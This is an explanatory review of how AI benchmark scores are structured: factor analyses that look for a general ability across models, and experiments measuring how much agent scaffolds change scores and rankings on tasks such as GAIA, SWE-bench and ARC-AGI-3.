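| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
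|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 0.870 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.825 |
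| τ-Bench | Customer-service jobs with tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 |

Two large studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested thousands of open models on six benchmarks. Kearns analyzed one of the six, BIG-Bench Hard, which contains puzzles such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. Parallel analysis of 4,395 models' scores on 19 kinds of puzzle supported keeping five factors.

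In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from all six benchmarks and more than 4,000 models. They preferred a "bifactor" structure, in which every question depends on one general factor and one factor specific to its benchmark. This structure is close to the sum in the first section. Structures with only a general factor or with six unrelated abilities described the data less well.

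The specific factors mattered most at the top of the leaderboard. When the researchers re-ranked the models by the general factor alone, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the old one, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there. To come first, a model usually needs a specific strength or luck as well as general ability, and that strength or luck may not help it elsewhere.

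### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer, whose date-adjusted correlations appeared in the previous section, argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. The evidence is the first principal component of the same four benchmarks whose correlations fell from period to period:

| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
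| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the last fall to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, but the evidence for that fall is no stronger here than in the correlations, since completely unrelated scores from four models would give a first component of about 60%. Unrelated scores from seven or eight models would give a little under 50%, so the values of 80% and 92% do show a strong common dimension. The fall between those two periods may be real, though it is based on only 15 models.

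When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept the old ones in the table, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance, because the table again mixed models from different years. Krakauer also adjusted the scores on five benchmarks for release date, which lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Parallel analysis still kept only one component.

Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but it is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The first component is almost a plain average of the five benchmarks, so a model that is above its own average on one must be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal spread, that alone makes the average correlation −0.25. The individual pairs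 are more informative. Competition maths and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school maths and coding at 0.53, which suggests two loose groups.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Of these, agentic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0 | A general factor and one narrower factor |
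| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 0 | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0 | Five factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | 0 | A general factor and one per benchmark |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 2 | One factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0 | One principal component |

The choice of tests is probably the largest reason. A factor can appear only if several tests share it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM includes four tests of predicting or judging ordinary sentences, which the later studies leave out. Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor in ten benchmarks, but they also gave ten models a human intelligence test, Raven's matrices, as pictures. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With a few more tests of that kind in the table, parallel analysis might have kept a second factor.

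The size of the general factor also depends on which models are included. A wide range of ability enlarges it, just as it raises correlations. Most entries on an open leaderboard are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, which *AI Cartography* calls "pseudo-replication". Because these versions are not independent observations, they make the results look more precise than they are and shift the factors towards whatever distinguishes the largest model families.

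The early HELM study shows how much near-duplicate models can distort a factor. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of its 29 models. On the reasoning factor, two successive versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci scored 3.58 and 3.11, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor largely reflected the gap between one model line and the rest rather than differences among models in general. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-duplicates do not seem to have distorted their general factor much. However, even their smallest sample may contain many models with a common ancestor.

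Missing scores further limit which benchmarks can be analyzed. Krakauer's table had 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the cells were empty. Developers no longer run old tests on new models, and companies have withdrawn many old models, so nobody can run new tests on those. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified was in the table but had scores for only 21% of the models, too few to include it in the analysis.

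The same answers from the same models can suggest either one dominant ability or two of about equal importance, depending on the scale used for the scores. When Kearns analysed raw accuracy, the largest of the five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors shared. After the scores were converted to something close to log-odds, with an allowance for guessing, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%.

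A good fit doesn't prove that the chosen factors are real, either. *AI Cartography* randomly shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted the models, and the more flexible models still fitted well.

### A factor describes a population

The number of factors would matter less if each factor were clearly an ability that models have. Critics doubt this and question the factors' *construct validity*, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Large houses, for example, tend to have more bedrooms and more bathrooms, so a factor analysis of houses would find a general factor. But adding a bedroom to a house does not add a bathroom. The factor describes how houses differ from one another, and no single thing inside a house produces both kinds of room.

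Language models' scores on different tasks could correlate even if no single ability caused them. Suppose maths and coding depended on completely separate parts of a model. Labs with larger budgets would probably pay for more training in both, so scores in maths and coding would correlate across labs, and factor analysis would find one general factor. Any lab could break the pattern by spending only on coding. Krakauer draws a related distinction between psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test scores, and psychological *g*, which would be a real cause of them. Psychologists have known since 1916 that tests can correlate without a single cause if they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

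Kearns adds three reasons to think the problem is worse for AI than for people. Developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, so the available models are not a fair sample. The population of models also changes so quickly that the factors may differ from one year to the next, for which Kearns cites Zhou and colleagues (2025). Finally, language models have a known design setting, their number of parameters, that strongly affects nearly every score, so a general factor might be little more than an indirect measure of size.

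Size clearly explains part of the general factor. In *AI Cartography*, the general factor rose with size more steeply and more reliably than any of the benchmark-specific factors. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion that disappears once the analysis includes size, but the thesis's own figures do not support this. The dominant factor split in two when Kearns changed the scale of the scores, before size entered the model, and adding size barely changed the split. When Kearns instead removed the part of each score that size predicts, the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3 out of 19, so about four fifths of the common dimension remained. Size also accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

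The rest could come from better data, better training methods or more skilled staff, all of which tend to help with many tasks at once. None of these is an ability inside a model, so removing the effect of size does not answer the objection.

### It can still predict

A factor can help predict whether agent A will lead elsewhere even if it is not an ability, just as an estate agent can use the number of bedrooms to guess the number of bathrooms. For this purpose, the factor only needs to predict scores that were not part of the analysis.

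Kearns tested this by leaving out one kind of puzzle at a time and predicting how the strongest 20% of models would score on it. Each model's position on the factors was estimated from the other 18 puzzles, and the scores of the weakest 80% of models on the missing puzzle showed how it related to those factors. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's factor model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The first two are not statistically distinguishable, but both beat size on all 19 puzzles, so the other scores contained useful information that size did not. Kearns also describes work by Ruan and colleagues (2024), who summarised seven benchmarks in three principal components and used these, with the results of weaker models, to predict how strong models would do on quite different tasks.

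These successes depend on new models coming from the same kind of process as the old ones. If every lab trains for everything, a general factor will keep predicting well even if nothing inside the models corresponds to it. If one lab trains heavily for research tasks, its model won't fit the pattern that produced the factor, and the prediction for that model will be wrong where we most need it to be right. The objection therefore matters in practice, because we can use a factor to estimate what usually goes with a lead of a given size, but not to determine whether agent A is a usual case. Epoch AI's component analysis found a second dimension, "Claudiness", that seems to reflect differences between labs, which a later section discusses.

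### Two agentic benchmarks

Across the seven studies, only two benchmarks test agents, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, and both appear in the analysis of 156 models. Neither tests open-ended research. SciCode is the closest in subject, but its tasks are to write pieces of scientific code rather than complete a whole project.

The two agentic benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, loaded on the general factor at 0.834 and 0.818, only a little below the average. Like Zhu's correlations, this suggests that tool-using work draws on the same general factor as the other benchmarks. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 70% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores and 67% in τ-Bench scores, compared with 89% for GPQA Diamond. It therefore leaves about a third of the variation between models on agentic work unexplained, and the analysis cannot separate specific skill from noise in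 that remainder.

The study could not easily have found a separate factor for agentic work either, because it had only two agentic tests. Analysts normally want at least three tests for each factor, since two give too little information to work out both loadings. The study's one-factor result means that eight written tests and two agentic ones look one-dimensional. Testing whether research-style tasks have their own factor would require scores for about a hundred models on several such tasks. Most research benchmarks cover a dozen models or fewer, because a single attempt can take hours and cost a lot of money.

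The figure of 75% also comes from a wide range of models. If frontier models vary in general ability only 0.3 times as much as models overall, as in the previous section's example, and the variation peculiar to each benchmark stays the same, the general factor's share of the variance on Terminal-Bench falls from 70% to

*0.70 × 0.3² / (0.70 × 0.3² + 0.30) = 17%*

The true share is probably somewhat higher, since strong models may also have similar specific skills. Still, if agents A and B run on frontier models, even a perfect measure of general ability would explain only a small part of a typical gap between them on a task like those in Terminal-Bench.

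## How far can the scaffold alone move a score?

The scaffold may explain some of the gap between agents that general ability leaves unexplained. Researchers can measure its effect by running the same model on the same tasks in different scaffolds. In experiments so far, changing the scaffold has changed a model's score by between 0 and 80 percentage points. The largest changes came when one scaffold didn't give the model something the task required.

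### What a scaffold changes during a run

A scaffold can affect what the model knows from the first prompt. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) describe two open-source coding agents, Goose, which lists the project's files in the first prompt, and OpenCode, which leaves the model to find them. A scaffold also adds its own instructions, which can conflict with the task's. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found such a conflict on a web-research benchmark that requires a blank answer when an agent cannot find the information. The scaffold's instructions called for a different signal, so some models explained why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

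Tools affect what the model can do and how many steps it needs. SWE-Agent, a scaffold for fixing bugs, provides special commands for editing code. Terminus-2, which the Terminal-Bench team built to compare models neutrally, provides only a terminal. More tools are not always better. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut its tools from 15 to two.

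When the record of a run grows too long for the model, some scaffolds use *truncation*, which deletes the oldest text, and others use *compaction*, which replaces the history with a summary. Summaries lose information too. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says each compaction can leave out why an earlier fix failed. Codex now has an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search the older text.

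Errors are common even in successful runs. In logs from two benchmarks of scientific work, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents almost never finished without at least one failed tool call. Scaffolds handle these failures differently. Terminus-2, for example, retries up to three times, according to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026). In Kapoor and colleagues' data, agents that corrected an error partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that used tools to check their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are only correlations, and errors may be easier to correct on easy tasks.

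Scaffolds also differ in their stopping rules. In Vats and Golev's tests, Goose could run for at most 40 turns, while OpenCode could continue until a 15-minute time limit. Some scaffolds end the run when the model first states that it has finished, and others require a check first.

Small improvements at each step can add up to a large difference on a long task. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of making an error it never recovers from. It completes a 50-step task 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A scaffold that catches half of these errors raises the success rate to 61%. On a five-step task, the same scaffold raises the rate only from 90% to 95%.

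The three scaffolds that Zhang and colleagues compared added such features in stages. The minimal one had no compaction, retries or checks. The second added shortened context, a simpler tool list and retries, which raised the three models' scores by 3.5 to 7 points. The third added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state, which raised scores by another 1.5 to 9 points. Each model attempted the tasks only twice with each scaffold, so the estimated gain from each stage is imprecise, but every model gained 8.5 to 13 points in total.

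### A preregistered experiment

Starace published the hypotheses and design of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Each has one correct answer, and finding it may require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Starace used the 53 questions at Level 1 and the 86 harder ones at Level 2. Five models attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

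In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting until it gives an answer. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles. The planner writes the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater judges the answer and can send it back. In Planner-then-Executor, the model writes a full plan without tools, and the plan is then carried out from a fresh prompt.

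These are the Level 2 results, leaving out runs that ended because of a software defect. The gaps come from the unrounded scores.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
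| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for some model at Level 1, and Haiku's gap there was 25. The prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold was wrong overall. It was right within the Claude family at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest of the three, but at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all. In a statistical analysis of both levels together, scaffold effects did differ between models, but not in the predicted direction.

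Starace also expected Planner-Actor-Rater to beat ReAct at Level 2, but it clearly did so only for the Claude models. Another prediction was that Planner-then-Executor would have an advantage on questions with attached documents. The results did not support this, but only 16 questions had them.

The experiment has several flaws, and the most important is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so any comparison with it mixes the effects of the tools and the scaffold's structure. Starace acknowledges this and calls the comparison between the other two scaffolds the clean one. In that comparison, the Level 2 gap is 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. Almost all of the 28-point gap for Opus therefore depends on including ReAct. The prediction that failed also looks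 better here, since Haiku, the weakest model, is by far the most sensitive to the scaffold, although Gemini's 11 points do not fit the prediction well.

The different tools may also explain some of the behaviour Starace recorded. At Level 2, agents in ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 in Planner-then-Executor. A browser can take several calls to do what a search tool does in one. When a tool call failed, agents in ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in Planner-then-Executor.

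The software defect affected 314 runs, all with Claude models and all in the two planning scaffolds. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended the runs. If these runs are left out, the Level 2 gap is 28 points for Opus and 22 for Sonnet. If they count as wrong answers, it is 14 and 10. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That is probably too generous, because the defect tended to affect long runs in which the software had already cleared some web addresses from the context. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

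Starace had also planned to let the models reason before answering, but turned reasoning off after pilot runs showed unpredictable costs. A separate planning step may serve some of the same purpose as reasoning, so the planning scaffolds might help less when models run at their usual settings, with reasoning on.

The smaller gaps are less convincing because the best of three scores minus the worst can't be negative. A confidence interval for that difference will nearly always exclude zero, even if the scaffolds are equally good. Starace notes that the interval for GPT-5.5 narrowly excludes zero, but this is very weak evidence of a real effect. The same problem inflates other gaps between the best and worst of several scaffolds.

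### Swapping scaffolds on coding tasks

Kapoor and colleagues found larger differences with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on many benchmarks with common software. One of the benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They compared SWE-Agent with a generalist scaffold that they had built to work on several benchmarks:

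| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 points |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 points |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 34% | 16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 points |

By their count, SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12 pairs. Most of these scores come from a single run of 50 tasks, so each has a standard error of about 7 points. A later version of the leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, includes two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same scaffold, which scored 54% and 68%. The 12-point difference for Opus 4.1 in the table could therefore be luck, but the differences of more than 30 points could not.

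The pattern suggests that the generalist scaffold did not work properly with OpenAI's models on these bug-fixing tasks. o3's run cost $586 and solved none of them. Yet with the same scaffold, o4-mini at low effort scored 58% on GAIA, compared with 48% in a scaffold designed for web research. The pairing could therefore work on other tasks, even though it did badly at fixing bugs. Practical obstacles could have such an effect. In the logs of three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks.

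A better-measured example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder bug-fixing benchmark. Scale Labs, which maintains the benchmark, says its public set has 731 tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 9.5-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

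But the higher figure is questionable. Zhang and colleagues took it from a software vendor's page, and Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the same 731 tasks and got 49.75%. The model scored 50.21% in Cursor and 51.80% in Auggie, which Joobandi's company makes. Using Joobandi's result, Claude Code adds about 4 points to the standard scaffold's score, rather than 9.5.

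Even that gain may have little to do with Claude Code's design. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, where the model has only a terminal. If the conditions were otherwise similar, the standard scaffold was lowering the model's score, and switching to a very plain one was enough to raise it. The same evaluation found that GPT models did better in Codex than in Terminus-2, by 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4.

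### Preserving a model's reasoning

The largest effect of all comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The organisation behind the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of games that it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

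| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were obtained at different effort settings, maximum in one scaffold and high in the other. At the same effort, the difference between the scaffolds ranges from 36 to 80 points.

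The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts the history when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

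GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and compaction replaced deletion, and it produced about a sixth as much text. At maximum effort, Astra cost $26,098 to run in the Standard harness and $17,332 with the Provider Adapter.

Oddly, Astra also did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%) when using the Standard harness. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model did more of its thinking in notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

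OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which score is more useful. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products, because it also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize wants a minimal scaffold that treats every company's models alike, and expects a future artificial general intelligence to succeed even with a scaffold that simple. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

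Comparing two companies' scores can be very misleading when they come from different scaffolds. The results table in OpenAI's announcement puts Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a gap of about 70 points, but a footnote says that Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold. With Astra's best score in the Standard harness, the gap would have been 32.5 points. Opus 5 may have been just as limited by its scaffold. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level in the Strands Agents scaffold, although this is a vendor's claim and not an official score.

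### Scaffolds that made little difference

METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex would lengthen its estimates of models' time horizons. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and METR's simple ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in both Codex and METR's more elaborate Triframe scaffold. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for advice and several times for proposed actions. It then makes further calls to rate the proposals and carries out only the top-rated one.

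To allow for chance, METR resampled its tasks many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

METR also looked for faults that could have hidden an advantage for the native scaffolds. Its staff read transcripts of tasks on which those scaffolds had done much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and corrected the scores. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

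The result may be partly because developers built Claude Code and Codex to work alongside a person, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed its plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

METR's result does not rule out a moderate advantage for native scaffolds. METR used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller increase could matter a great deal when comparing two closely matched agents.

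Vats and Golev also found similar success rates, despite very different token use. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench, for 300 runs in total:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
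| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in success was 8 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 18, so an effect as large as many of those above is still possible. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, including a shared guide to solving such tasks. This removed one way scaffolds usually differ.

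OpenCode's reported token count per solved task is about 40 times Goose's, but the true ratio is probably smaller. Goose's totals average fewer than 800 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode with Qwen. An agent that sends its instructions and history to the model on every turn could hardly use so few, so Goose's count may leave out repeated text that the other counts include. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently, but consider the ratio robust.

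The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose usually stopped without a solution when it got stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or reached its limit of 40 turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time with MiniMax than with Qwen. Agents with the same total score can also solve different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of 39 tasks.

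Changing one rule within a scaffold often has even less effect. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared a basic agent with a variant called Stop-and-report on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the variant, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.5 points lower and 2.25 points higher, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

### When to expect a large effect

In the comparisons with small effects, every scaffold gave the model a workable way to run commands, see the results and try again. Beyond that, a better file editor or a more elaborate planning routine added little. Large effects usually appeared when one scaffold lacked something important. The Standard harness discarded reasoning that Astra needed for its next move, and the generalist scaffold hardly worked with several OpenAI models on bug fixing. ReAct's lack of a search tool may have been a similar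 handicap on GAIA.

Scores also depend on how much effort evaluators put into finding such problems. METR read transcripts and repaired faults before drawing conclusions, which is part of *elicitation*, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. A new scaffold that nobody has tested with a particular model is much more likely to lower that model's score by 30 points than a switch between mature scaffolds is to raise it by 30.

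How much harm a scaffold fault does depends on the task. Forgetting earlier reasoning does little harm if the agent can read everything it needs from a file. It does a lot of harm in an ARC-AGI-3 game, where each discovery about the rules builds on earlier ones. Reproducing a research paper is somewhat similar, because an agent may spend hours learning which settings fail, and it will repeat the failures if its scaffold drops that information. But it can also write results to disk, which should make it less dependent on the scaffold's memory than an agent playing ARC-AGI-3.

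Stronger models probably need less help from the scaffold with some things than with others. GPT-5.4 gained much less from Codex than GPT-5 did, and in the GAIA comparison with equal tools, Haiku was far more sensitive to the scaffold than Opus. A good model can plan without a separate planner and recover from a clumsy tool. But if the scaffold deletes information, the model can only work it out again, and Astra still lost 36 points that way at maximum effort. This may be why the results don't consistently show scaffolds mattering either less or more as models improve.

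A better scaffold does not replace a better model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, notes that newer models often raise success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by more than 10%.

The scaffolds' share of agent A's 20-point lead over agent B depends mainly on whether both scaffolds work properly with their models on this kind of task. If both keep a usable history, provide suitable tools and recover from ordinary errors, they probably account for less than 10 points. If B's scaffold drops its model's reasoning or cannot submit its work correctly, that alone could account for all 20.

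## Does changing the scaffold change which model wins?

Suppose agents A and B both move to the same new scaffold. If it helps every model equally, both scores rise and A keeps its lead. The lead changes only if the scaffold suits one model better than the other, which is the model–scaffold interaction in the first section's sum. When two models attempt the same task in the same scaffold, the task baseline and the average scaffold effect cancel, which leaves

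*gap = difference in general ability + difference in model–benchmark interaction + difference in model–scaffold interaction + chance*

Here are four invented scaffolds that A and B could both switch to:

| New scaffold | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Adds 10 points to both | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Adds 10 to A and 2 to B | 75 | 47 | 28 |
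| Adds 2 to A and 10 to B | 67 | 55 | 12 |
| Takes 10 from A and adds 15 to B | 55 | 60 | −5 |

If model A leads model B, a new scaffold reverses their order only if it raises B's score relative to A's by more than A's original lead. A small difference in how the change affects the two models can therefore reverse a narrow lead, but usually not a large one.

A lead can also shrink in percentage points without any interaction. A scaffold that adds 1.5 to both agents' log-odds takes A from 65% to 89% and B from 45% to 79%, so A's lead falls from 20 points to 11. An equal gain in log-odds cannot reverse the order, so a reversal must come from an interaction or from chance.

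### Splitting the variation into parts

Hardy and colleagues estimated the size of each part from Holistic Agent Leaderboard results. The data cover 29,923 pass-or-fail attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks.

The analysis models the log-odds of success as a sum of effects: how hard the task is, how able the model is, how good the scaffold is, and how well particular models, scaffolds and tasks suit one another. It treats each kind of effect as drawn from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. A wide curve for models means models differ a lot in ability. The analysis can separate these effects because the data overlap. For example, nine of the models appear on all nine benchmarks, which makes it possible to distinguish a model that does well everywhere from one that does well on a single benchmark.

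These are the main estimates, as standard deviations in log-odds:

| Source of variation | Estimate | 95% interval | Affects a gap between two models in the same scaffold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 | No |
| General ability of the model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 | Yes |
| Scaffold, on average | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 | No |
| Scaffold on a particular benchmark | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 | No |
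| Model on a particular benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 | Yes |
| Model in a particular scaffold | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 | Yes |
| Model in a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 | Yes |
| Model on a particular task | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 | Yes |
| Scaffold on a particular task | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 | No |

Scaffolds differ about as much as models do, but those differences don't affect which model wins when the models share a scaffold. The effects in the two model–scaffold rows do affect which model wins. Because variances add, their combined standard deviation is √(0.36² + 0.55²) = 0.66, slightly less than that of general ability. About 70% of that variance is specific to one benchmark, so a scaffold that suits a model on web tasks may well not suit the same model on coding tasks.

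### Reliable rankings of systems, unreliable rankings of models

The reliability figures in the first section come from this analysis. Reliability is the share of variance in the scores that reflects what we want to measure:

*reliability = signal / (signal + noise)*

Reliability also equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores. If both follow bell curves, a ranking with a reliability of 0.15 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order 63% of the time. This rises to 75% for a reliability of 0.5, 87% for 0.84 and 97% for 0.99.

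A scaffold that suits its model counts as signal when we rank complete systems, but as noise when we rank the models themselves. On a single benchmark with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the noise in a ranking of models is

*noise = (model–task variance) / t + (model–scaffold variance) / s + (remaining variance) / (t × s)*

Hardy and colleagues found these reliabilities on the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Ranking of systems | Ranking of models | Ranking of models with unlimited tasks |
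|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (bug fixing) | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
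| GAIA (general assistance) | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Model rankings are most reliable on the three benchmarks closest to research work. This is encouraging for agent A, whose task resembles those in CORE-Bench Hard. But models also had the widest range of scores on that benchmark, which makes them easier to rank, so the result may not hold for two frontier models.

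Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree when the same models attempt the same tasks in both. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.151 for Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). These two benchmarks clearly differ, but the uncertainty is so large that most of the others can't be ranked.

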